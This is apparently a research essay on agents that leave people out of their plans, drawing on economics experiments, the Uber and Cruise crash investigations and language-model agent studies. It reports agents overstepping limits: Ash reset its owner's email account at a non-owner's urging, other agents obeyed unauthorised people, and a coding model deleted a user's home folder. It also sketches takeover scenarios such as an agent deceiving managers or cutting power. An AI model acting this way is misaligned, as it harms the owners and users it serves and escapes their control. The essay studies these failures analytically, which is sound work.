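In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, each entrant beyond the market's capacity lowered the total payoff by $10. Among confident recruits, ranking by skill attracted nearly three extra entrants per round, and the average round lost money. Camerer and Lovallo attributed this to "reference group neglect", meaning that people who signed up because they were good at quizzes forgot that everyone else had done the same.

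Danková and Servátka could not reproduce this. Profits were only about $3 lower overall in the skill rounds, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.19), and the effect was not significantly larger among people who knew in advance that skill would matter. A second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added up numbers, found no effect of skill or of recruitment. But the replication does not refute the original result for men. The quiz covered sport and current events, and the women who signed up did worse on it than the men, so they sensibly entered less often. When the researchers left out the two sessions that used mazes, they found weak evidence of extra entry in the skill rounds (p = 0.08).

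Other market-entry experiments have found too many entrants when the task is easy and too few when it is hard. People seem to judge how well they will do without fully considering that an easy task is easy for their rivals too. If they ignored their rivals completely, they would enter too often in both cases.

The participants expected rivals. In Danková and Servátka's skill rounds, they forecast 6.23 entrants on average, and the actual number was 6.26. Camerer and Lovallo also concluded that underestimating the number of competitors did not explain why people entered. Participants allegedly overlooked how good their competitors were. These experiments cannot show that this omission survives experience, because nobody learned their rank until the end.

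### Predicting what others do but not why

Eyster and Rabin's cursed equilibrium (2005) formalizes this kind of omission. In its full form, each player correctly predicts how often others take each action but treats those actions as unrelated to the others' private information. Esponda and Pouzo prove that it is the special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium in which players observe everything but can consider only models without that connection.

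Suppose a woman would beat 80% of the general population at the quiz, but only people in the top quarter sign up. She would beat only a fifth of those who enter. If ten others enter, she expects two to beat her, but about eight will. In a market with room for six, she expects to come third and win $10, but comes ninth and loses $10.

Trade provides a case where the omission does survive experience. A buyer names a price x, and a seller accepts if x is at least the asking price A. The item is worth V to the buyer. The true expected profit is

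Pr(A ≤ x) · (E[V | A ≤ x] − x),

because a higher price attracts better items. A cursed buyer replaces E[V | A ≤ x] with the overall average E[V].

Suppose half of the sellers ask 10 for an item worth 12, and the other half ask 14 for an item worth 26. Offering 14 earns an average of 19 − 14 = 5, while offering 10 earns 2 half the time, an average of 1. A cursed buyer who sees every item, even those he doesn't buy, learns that the average value is 19 and correctly offers 14. But if he starts by offering 10 and sees only the items he buys, every item he sees is worth 12. He concludes that paying 14 would lose him 2, so he keeps offering 10 and earns a fifth of what he could, even though he has correctly predicted the value of every item he bought.

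This mistake is harder to correct than the second robot's. Esponda and Pouzo show that an action is stable exactly when it is the only best choice under every belief that best fits the data it produces. Stable means that agents with nearly the same beliefs will probably also end up taking the action. The buyer's price of 10 meets this condition, but always using corridor B does not, because a robot that has only used B might believe that A takes 5 seconds and try it. It would then learn that A takes 20 and go back to B.

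### Training in a world that waits

Training can produce the same kind of trap, because it changes an agent's policy in whatever direction raises its reward. Suppose two policies do a task equally well, but one also checks whether anyone else has changed something. When the agent is alone in its environment, both policies finish the task, so the agent never makes an error from which it could learn to check. If each check takes a little time and the reward favours speed, training will remove the habit.

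The robot that always uses B could go and look at A, but an agent in training cannot discover, by exploring, people whom its designers left out of the environment. A model learned in such an environment may predict it perfectly and still fail outside it, like the small model of Baltieri and colleagues' controller and switch.

The clearest evidence that training causes omissions in language-model agents comes from Schneider and colleagues' experiment with *Frogger*. One copy of the model trained in a version of the game where the cars moved only when the frog did. At the start, about 40% of its games ended in a wrong move. After 640 training steps, almost none did. Misjudging the cars reduced its reward, so the model learned to avoid them. But it had no reason to learn to limit its thinking, because the cars waited while it thought. Once the cars kept moving, thinking for too long became its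 only way of losing.

Changing only the software around the model helped much less than changing its training. One such program let the model keep thinking while a second process turned its unfinished reasoning into quick moves. Across both games, the model averaged 18% of the possible reward on unfamiliar tasks with or without this program. With the full method of training in a moving world, it averaged 83%. The problem therefore seems to lie mainly in what the model had learned.

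This shows that a world that waits can cause an omission, but only for one 4-billion-parameter model in two simple games. The cars in them have no goals and do not respond to the frog. For actors that do, the closest evidence is still Carroll and colleagues' *Overcooked* experiment, in which agents worked better with people after training with an imitation of a person. Those agents were small networks that, unlike today's language models, had not learned from human text.

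For the coding agents that overlooked their partners, the explanation is plausible but untested. Khatua and colleagues and Mediratta and colleagues varied how the agents worked together and what they knew, but not how they were trained. A direct test would train two copies of a large model on the same programming tasks, one alone and the other alongside partners who keep changing the code. Both copies would then work with new partners, some predictable and some not. If the copy trained alone overlooked both kinds equally, its training would be the likely cause. If it took account of the predictable partners but overlooked unpredictable ones who mattered just as much, that would support the simplification hypothesis.

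## What part has it played in accidents with deployed systems?

Self-driving cars record what their software detects and predicts at each moment. After an accident, investigators can use this record to tell whether the software missed a person, detected the person but planned as if they weren't there, or had no way of taking them into account. Two accidents are especially well documented. Records for language-model agents are less complete, and the known harm has mostly been to files and accounts.

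### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own experimental driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software kept tracking her until the car hit her at 39 miles per hour, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

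The software labelled each object and used the label to assume a goal for it. It assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. To predict a path, the software combined the goal with the object's past positions. But whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions, leaving only the current one, which was not enough to show which way the object was moving.

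| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
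| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and it gave the operator no warning during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

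Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs about 41 metres to stop within these limits, a distance it would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. It was therefore too late to stop at 1.2 seconds before impact, but a correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough room.

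The NTSB found that the designers had not provided for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The software could predict such a person's path from their speed, but only while it consistently labelled them a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed in such places. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing mid-block, and the company trained operators to expect them.

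The investigation does not establish why Uber left this out of the software. Recognising a person with a bicycle at night is difficult, which fits the idea that designers omit what their system cannot handle. But remembering where an object was half a second earlier is easy, and Uber added this after the crash. It also allowed for people crossing mid-block and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the later software on the sensor data from the crash. The software correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

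The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. The contributing factors included Uber's poor management of risk, weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

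Uber's safety plan also failed to model the operator properly, in effect treating her attention as fixed when it depended on how the car behaved. The plan relied on her to watch the road constantly, but people tend to pay less attention to an automated system that seldom needs them. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk.

### A person under the car

The second accident, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, involved a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. A woman crossed against the signal, passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped briefly, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She was severely injured but survived, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how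 GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported.

Cruise (2024) released a heavily redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent found that the software had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. The software compared each one's predicted path with the taxi's, but did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the report's separate timelines and found that almost two seconds before the woman and the Nissan collided, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision.

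The software therefore represented both of the other actors but left the interaction between them out of its plan. It is less clear whether this omission affected the outcome. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision. But it also calculated that the taxi could have avoided her by starting to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed there, so a taxi that began braking at the first collision should have stopped in time. A human driver probably could not have stopped in the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions. Exponent estimated that a driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to react to such an unexpected event at night and more than a second to stop.

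Koopman also criticises the taxi for accelerating earlier, during the whole 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane. It more than doubled its speed in that time because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. This prediction was correct, but a lower speed would have given the taxi more time to respond when something unexpected happened.

The dragging had a different cause. Just before impact, most of the woman's body was too low and too close for the taxi's laser sensors to detect. They picked up only a raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she was at the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the taxi to make an emergency stop after some collisions and to pull over after others. The taxi treated this one as a side impact and pulled over. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map it did not recognise this. A camera had the woman's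 legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The taxi finally stopped because its wheels were not turning normally.

The designers had planned for collisions with people. When responding to a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person, so its failure to identify the woman did not matter. The failure was one of perception, because the software had lost track of where she was. There is no sign that anyone left her out of the software's planning because people are hard to predict or control.

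However, the plan left out the possibility that the software was wrong about what the taxi had hit. The taxi began moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the taxi was already pulling over. Like the QMDP planner in the tiger problem, the taxi's software assigned no value to finding out more before acting. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for the remote staff. He suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to move promptly because it had been heavily criticized for stranded robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, the designers considered other road users but gave too little weight to someone who might be under the car.

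Ordinary driving would probably not have exposed the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so at those rates the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that, with the corrected version, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

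### School buses, and a cause not yet known

A more recent robotaxi case looks similar, but investigators have not established its cause. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles after many reports of the company's cars passing stopped school buses with red lights flashing or stop arms extended. Waymo had told the regulator that in November 2025 it finished updating its software to fix this. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after that date, and the query will examine why. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

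Drivers must stop for a school bus because children may step out from behind it. A car that drives past might have planned as if there were no children, failed to see the stop arm, or seen it and misjudged whether the rule applied on that side of the road. Someone watching from the pavement could not tell which had happened, so without the software's records, the incidents cannot count as evidence for or against the simplification hypothesis.

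### Two writers, one file

A coding agent that leaves something out of its plan can destroy people's work without anyone noticing at first. For example, an agent may start rewriting a file it has read while the file's owner adds a paragraph and saves. When the agent then saves its own version, based on the earlier text, the owner's paragraph disappears. Programmers call this a lost update. If the owner saves last from an old copy, the agent's work is lost instead.

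Users and developers of several popular code editors have reported versions of this problem. One open request for VS Code is for a strict mode that would stop agents' edits from corrupting files that others are changing at the same time. The developers of Zed, another editor, are tracking what should happen when an agent tries to write to a file that has the user's unsaved changes.

In the simple case, the designers made the omission. They gave the agent a command that replaces a whole file, which is safe only if nobody has changed the file since the agent last read it. Early planning research similarly assumed a static world. The language model might have the information that the user is typing, but the tool has no way to use it. The tool could check whether the file has changed and refuse to overwrite it if so. This wouldn't require predicting what the user will write, so the difficulty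 of predicting people doesn't explain the omission.

Two people using a badly designed shared folder can lose each other's work in the same way, and database designers knew about the problem long before language models existed. Agents probably make it more common, because they write quickly and often work while the user is still editing.

A fault in Google's coding program Antigravity shows that an agent can lose work even when it notices another writer's change. When an agent starts to create a file, the editor's automatic save can save an empty one first. The agent then finds that the file already exists and skips the rest of its writing, so the content is lost. The benchmark agents that overwrote a colleague's code had also noticed someone else's change and misunderstood it, but in Antigravity the change comes from a timer in the editor.

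### An agent with more than one person to answer to

Most assistants take instructions from one user. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what happened when other people could also talk to the agent. In February 2026 they set up six language-model agents, each with an owner, its own email account, lasting memory and broad control over a virtual computer. For two weeks, 20 researchers chatted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

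In the first case study, Natalie, a researcher, asked Chris's agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. As she kept pressing, it looked for alternatives and offered to reset its whole email account on the computer, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash carried out the reset, lost access to its email, and did not properly check that the secret was gone.

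Ash's plan took account of Natalie's wishes but left out Chris's interests. Ash sought confirmation from Natalie, who wanted the email deleted, although Chris had authority over the account. The agent software kept a file with basic information about the owner and put it into the model's input at every turn, so Ash very likely had the information that Chris was its owner. If so, this is a case of an agent representing something but not using it in its plan.

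Ash could also have easily taken Chris into account by sending a message on Discord, the chat service where the agents talked to their owners. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents usually asked people for instructions readily, even when told to act on their own. A more likely explanation than difficulty is that the model gave most weight to whoever was in the conversation, though the study did not test this. Language models learn to be helpful to the person they are talking to, and in most of their training that person is the only one whose wishes matter.

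The wider list of failures includes agents that followed instructions from people with no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and accepted false identities. Not all of these involve leaving someone out. An agent deceived by an impostor has taken the other person into account but is wrong about who they are. Another agent, told to check its email and reply when appropriate, had not kept track of its earlier replies and kept answering the same messages, because nobody had told it when to stop.

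Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen. They also tested the software with several users who may not trust each other, a use its developers had deliberately not designed for and had warned against.

### Harm without a missing person

Agents also cause damage when no other actor is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files while working in Codex, its coding program. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, said this most often happened when users gave the model full access to their computers without the usual protections.

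The model was mistaken about what the variable $HOME referred to. $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point it to a temporary folder, but then deleted the user's real personal folder by mistake. The files belonged to a person, but the plan would have been just as wrong on a computer that nobody else ever used.

Almost any mistake that hurts someone could be described as an omission. In this case, one could argue that an agent that had thought about the user would have checked before deleting anything. But if all such mistakes counted as omissions, no accident could be evidence against the simplification hypothesis.

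Damage can also build up gradually, as it did in the benchmark DELEGATE-52, which tested 19 models on long series of editing tasks. The documents came from 52 professional fields, including computer code, crystallography and musical notation. Even the strongest models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end of a long series. The errors were few but severe. If each edit damaged 1.4% of the content that was still intact, 20 edits would corrupt about 25% of the document.

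This damage comes from the model's own edits, without interference from anyone else. The models are several generations old, so the figures may not describe current ones. The models did more damage when irrelevant files were nearby, which goes against the idea that they were simplifying too much, since a model that was better at leaving things out might have done less harm.

### What hindsight adds

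Investigators study accidents because someone was harmed, so their reports can make an omission look more dangerous than it is. If only cars whose software ignores mid-block crossings ever hit people who cross there, every such accident would involve the omission, whether it caused harm once in a hundred trips or once in 10 million. The Tempe report is unusual because it also gives some information about trips without accidents. The software had the same type of weakness throughout its testing, but most of the roughly 50,000 trips along that route led to no recorded accident.

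Accident records can also hide cases in which the planner left something out. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and minor incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. These figures do not show whether the test cars had braked in ways that the drivers behind them did not expect. If they had, the software may have been planning without regard to those drivers, even though someone who only counted which vehicle hit which would blame the drivers. Robots that freeze in crowds are even less likely to appear in accident records, because a robot that stops unnecessarily seldom injures anyone.

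Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the one missing fact that mattered. Twenty road users around a car form 190 pairs that could collide, and almost none of them will. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to keep track of a pedestrian through a crash like the one in San Francisco. Their objection is reasonable for the exact sequence of events, which nobody could have been expected to foresee.

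Koopman replies that the designers did not have to foresee exactly what happened. The woman was standing in a traffic lane with a car coming towards her, and she might just as well have run back in front of the taxi to escape. A designer could have considered the general danger that someone trapped in the next lane may suddenly end up in the taxi's lane, without imagining how it would happen. The software could also have slowed down without predicting where she would go.

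A fair test of an alleged omission is whether someone could have named it before the accident, in terms general enough to be useful. The Tempe omission clearly passes, since Uber's own operators had met people crossing mid-block. The failure to consider a collision between two other road users probably passes too. It is less clear that anyone could have named in advance the raised leg that led the taxi to misjudge where the woman was.

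Even an omission that passes this test may not have caused the harm. The best way to find out whether it did is to replay the recorded data with one change at a time. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the software needed to expect people to cross there or only to remember where the woman had been. Two more runs, one with each of these changes alone, could have shown which was needed.

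## Could it cause harm on a large scale, or does it limit what agents can do?

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco each involved one self-driving car, and the companies could correct the software afterwards. A similar omission could do far more damage if the agent controlled something larger than a car, or if many agents made it at once. An agent might also change its surroundings until they matched its incomplete model, which could hurt people even as its predictions improved. But such omissions could also limit what an agent can do, because an agent that can't foresee how people will respond should be bad at carrying out plans against them.

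### Harm without hostility

Suppose an agent controls the dams on a river and aims to earn as much as possible from electricity. Its model includes rainfall, water levels and prices, but not the people who camp on the banks downstream. One night the price jumps, so the agent opens the gates, and the river rises 2 metres in a few minutes.

The agent would endanger the campers without being hostile to them. Harm like this could happen on a large scale only if the agent controls something that can hurt many people, its preferred plan endangers them, it has no reason to avoid endangering them, and nobody can stop it in time. Road accidents show that software can endanger people because its plan leaves them out. The scale of the harm depends mainly on how much control people will give such software and how closely they will supervise it, and the accidents are not evidence about either.

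A more capable agent would not necessarily be safer. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent cannot overlook much that its goals depend on, but revenue from electricity does not depend on the campers, so the agent can leave them out and still plan well. It leaves them out because they are irrelevant to its goal, not because they are hard to predict, so this kind of harm could occur even if the simplification hypothesis were false.

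Adding the campers to the model would not be enough to protect them. An agent whose goal gave their lives no weight could predict exactly how many would drown and open the gates anyway. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws a related distinction between removing an agent's incentive to do something and prohibiting it, because an agent without the incentive may still do it incidentally.

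*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) considers the extreme case of a very powerful system that works only on science and engineering and has no model of people. It argues that the best such systems would probably still come into conflict with humans, because certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any task. This argument is theoretical and concerns systems far more capable than any that existed in 2020, and no experiment directly supports it.

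### Two hundred sellers

Suppose that 200 trading agents each own a block of the same stock. Each has calculated that selling its block will lower the price by 0.1%, which is correct if nobody else sells. Bad news arrives, and they all sell at once. If the effects add up, the price falls by 200 × 0.1% = 20%.

Suppose also that the news reduced the real value of the shares by 5%, and that the price later recovers to that level. If the market carries out the orders one after another, sellers lose between 0.1% and 20%, or about 10% on average. An agent that kept its shares would have lost only 5%. Each agent's calculation would have been accurate if the others had done nothing, but the average loss was about 100 times larger than expected.

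The size of the fall depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Fall in price |
|---|---|
| All sell, and the effects add up | 20% |
| All sell, and each sale takes 0.1% off the current price | 18.1% |
| All sell, and the effect grows with the square root of the amount sold | 1.4% |
| The effects add up, but each agent sells with probability 0.05, independently | 1% on average |

The last row shows why timing matters. When agents act independently, about 10 of them sell, and the price rarely falls by more than 2%. A crash requires something that makes them act together, such as a shared news source or a shared design.

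The closest historical parallel is the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6% in a day. Many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling stock-index futures as prices fall. This can limit one investor's losses if enough others are willing to buy, but it works badly when many investors follow the same rule. Economists disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed, and share prices also fell sharply in countries where few investors used it.

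In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The US regulators' joint report describes a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs began rapidly passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The rule was reasonable if high volume meant plenty of buyers, but it left out the possibility that other programs were reacting to the sales. The fall in futures prices ended after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

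People chose the rules in both episodes, so the episodes are evidence about designers and investors, not about what agents learn to leave out. They also don't show that better models of other traders would prevent crashes. Suppose each of the 200 agents has borrowed money and has to sell if the price falls by 15%. An agent that foresees the others' sales has a reason to sell before they do, and a rumour may be enough to start the crash. Bank runs work in much the same way, even though depositors understand each other's motives well.

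### Agents with the same blind spots

*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even learning agents that model other agents' policies often assume those policies will stay the same. Agents trained this way could all change their behaviour at once, each expecting the others to continue as before.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Two of the six failure types it describes fit the trading example. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models go wrong in response to the same input. In "deficient theory of mind", agents make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do. The two together are worse than either alone, because the agents then act together without expecting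 to.

Their report was written for organisations that control all of their own agents, such as a company with separate agents for enrolling new employees, giving them computer access and setting up their pay. It excludes open markets, where agents have different owners and may have conflicting goals. It describes how such failures could happen and how to test for them, but doesn't estimate how much damage they would do. In Khatua and colleagues' experiment, the larger groups of coding agents interfered with each other's work, but the result was a program that failed its tests. Neither source shows language-model agents causing a market crash or harm of similar size.

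### Arranging the world to be simpler

An agent can also deal with something unpredictable by removing it. Suppose the robot that has to choose between two corridors parks a row of carts across the entrance to corridor A, leaving a gap that only it can fit through. Its model, which leaves out people, is now correct, and every trip takes 10 seconds, as it predicts. If the robot makes 100 trips a day, it saves 10 minutes compared with using corridor B. But if 200 staff each have to walk an extra 30 seconds, they lose 100 minutes in total.

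People often simplify their surroundings, usually for good reasons. Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* describes how supermarkets keep butter in the dairy section, so that shoppers don't have to remember where it is in each shop. Hospital staff cannot see germs, so instead of judging whether each surface is clean, they wash their hands, wrap clean instruments and disinfect everything on a schedule.

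Agre and Horswill also wrote a program, Toast, that simulates a cook. In one version, the eggs the cook is working on are on the counter or in the pan, and the rest are in the refrigerator. The program doesn't need a list of which eggs are in use, because any egg in view is one it should be cooking. They call this arrangement "cognitive autopoiesis", meaning that agents create the conditions their own thinking requires. They add that conflict can arise in shared spaces. A cook who rearranges a shared kitchen makes cooking easier for herself and possibly harder for everyone else.

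In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the political scientist James Scott describes governments doing this on a much larger scale. Officials in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue their forests would bring in, so they sorted trees into five sizes and estimated the timber in each. They ignored almost everything else, including the plants that local people used for food, fodder and medicine. Foresters then planted new forests to suit the calculation, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows.

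For nearly a century, these forests produced steady yields at low cost. But the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood that supported insects, birds and mammals, and these had helped build the soil. Once the trees had used up what the old forest had left behind, growth declined steeply. The forests were also more vulnerable to disease and storms. An official who checked only whether timber yields matched the forecast would have seen no problem for decades.

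In Scott's other example, France taxed houses from the 1790s until 1917 by their number of doors and windows, which were easy to count from outside and roughly matched a house's size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which Scott says damaged rural health for more than a century. The officials had treated the number of openings as fixed, but it depended on the tax, so the tax made their model less accurate. This differs from the forestry example, where the foresters made the trees fit their model.

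Simplification also has benefits. In Connecticut, people in Durham call the road between Durham and Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other towns have a Durham Road too. Scott points out that someone bleeding after a crash on the road to Guilford is better off if the ambulance service knows that road as Route 77. He chose his cases to illustrate a danger, so they do not show how often simplification ends badly.

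### Rewarding agents for predictable surroundings

Several experiments have trained agents to make their surroundings predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave an agent a higher reward for reaching states that resembled what it had already seen in the same game. If p(s) is the agent's estimate of the probability of state s, the reward is

r = log p(s).

The agent's reward for a state is the natural logarithm of that state's probability, so a state with probability 0.5 gives a reward of −0.7 and one with probability 0.01 gives −4.6. In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling and a crowded board is unusual, so the agent learned to clear rows. It played almost perfectly without any reward for the game itself. In a maze with enemies, an agent with an extra bonus for exploring learned to search for a safe room. Searching brought more surprises at first but far fewer later.

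These behaviours were useful because the surprises were mostly bad for the agent. Berseth and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour depends strongly on what it can observe. An agent that could not see the people around it would lose no reward by disrupting their lives, as long as its own observations stayed the same.

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, applied a similar idea to other actors. They argue that learning how another agent's strategy will change takes too much data, and that it may be easier to stop it from changing. Their agent's reward is

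(1 − β) R_task + β R_stable,

where R_task is the ordinary reward, β sets the balance between the two parts, and R_stable is lower the more the other agent's estimated strategy changes from one round to the next.

In one test, Wang and colleagues' agent drove a fast car that had to overtake a slower one before they reached an obstacle. If the agent passed on the left early enough, the other driver moved to the right in the next round. Otherwise, the other driver tried to cut the agent off in the lane the agent had last used. The agent learned to pass on the left every time, and it was the only agent tested that avoided all collisions. In another test, a speaker used a code to tell the agent where to go, and changed the code at random unless the agent came close. The agent learned to take a detour past the speaker, which kept the code the same. It outperformed even an agent that could see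 the speaker's current strategy.

This agent responds to the difficulty of predicting others, as we would expect from the simplification hypothesis, but it does not leave them out of its plans. It has to learn how they react to keep them from changing. The results are also weak evidence about what agents do by default, because the designers explicitly rewarded stability. The other actors were simulated and followed simple rules. A convention such as passing on the left can also be good for everyone.

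It is less clear who benefits when people are involved. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) considers an agent that influences people's energy use, and proposes rewarding it for keeping that use similar from day to day. The paper presents this as good for people, who would not have to cope with an unstable system, and possibly for the agent, which might learn more easily. However, the agent would also lose reward if someone started working nights and used energy at different times.

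### Learners that make their own task easier

Krueger and colleagues studied whether a system might change its surroundings when nobody has rewarded it for doing so. A program that recommends news and earns a reward for predicting clicks can improve by learning more about its readers, or by changing who reads the site and what they like until they are easier to predict.

In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero next time. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes 1 from it at the next step.

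Ordinary learners, which corrected each error as it came, almost never gave a worse prediction now to get an easier one later. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to make their later predictions easier scored better, so they were copied more often. With large populations, the learners often did this, although the researchers had not changed the measure of success.

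A second test used rewards like those of the prisoner's dilemma, with the learner playing against its own previous move. A simpler method, Q-learning, also settled on giving up immediate reward for later reward in three of five runs, even though the researchers had set it to maximize only immediate reward. Designers therefore cannot assume that a system with this setting will ignore its effects on the future.

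Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in the type of article the site showed them first, and they came back less often if they disliked it. Population-based training made the site's predictions more accurate and made readers' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

The simulation shows that a change in training method can make a system exploit these reactions more strongly. It does not show that real news sites have this effect, because the researchers built the reactions into the simulation. Regularly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own changes, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

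All of these experiments used simulations and networks that are tiny by current standards. None tested a language-model agent or showed a deployed system making real people more predictable. To cause harm on a large scale, an agent would also need enough control over people's surroundings that they could not easily leave or undo its changes.

### Would the weakness prevent deliberate harm?

An agent that set out to harm people on a large scale would often have to predict what they would do. To seize control of a company, for example, it might have to deceive the managers, win over some of the staff and avoid raising suspicion. If its plans worked only in its own predictions, as many did in Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, it would probably fail.

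Suppose a plan has ten steps, and at each one the agent has an 80% chance of correctly predicting how people will respond. If a single mistake ruins the plan, it succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 95% accuracy at each step, the probability rises to about 60%. Difficulty predicting people could therefore be a real protection against harm, but a moderate improvement in accuracy would remove much of it.

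A failed plan may still do harm before it fails. In a ten-step plan, an agent with 80% accuracy on each step completes an average of 3.6 steps before it makes a mistake or finishes. If the second step is to cut off a city's electricity, the agent does so 64% of the time, even though the whole plan fails 89% of the time. Failure gives less protection when the dangerous steps come early or people can't reverse them.

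Such planning has sometimes limited what agents could do and sometimes caused harm on a large scale. In 1427, the government of Florence tried to record everyone's name, wealth and land so that it could tax them more efficiently. According to Scott, the project failed largely because people stalled. Their resistance came early enough to stop it. The German foresters were managing trees, which could not resist, and their plan did most of its damage before it visibly failed.

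The trading example is a stronger objection. For each seller, the crash is a failed plan, and the harm consists entirely of 200 such failures. The campers on the riverbank are also at risk, because the dam agent does not need to predict what they will do for its plan to work.

An agent that is bad at predicting people might choose methods that rely less on prediction. For example, it can block a corridor with carts without knowing where anyone wants to go. The weakness therefore protects people better against deception than against force, speed or control of their surroundings. It might also be temporary, since an agent that survives its failures can learn from them.

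### Leaving people out on purpose

Designers might want to preserve an agent's inability to predict people if it makes deception harder. In the essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more effort into building some powerful AI systems without models of humans.

One of their reasons is that people's approval of a system's work is more independent evidence that the work is good if the system has no model of what people like. Suppose an AI system that does have such a model designs a city's transport network, and a panel of people approves the design. The design may be better at winning approval than at moving passengers, and no one could tell from the panel's approval whether it was.

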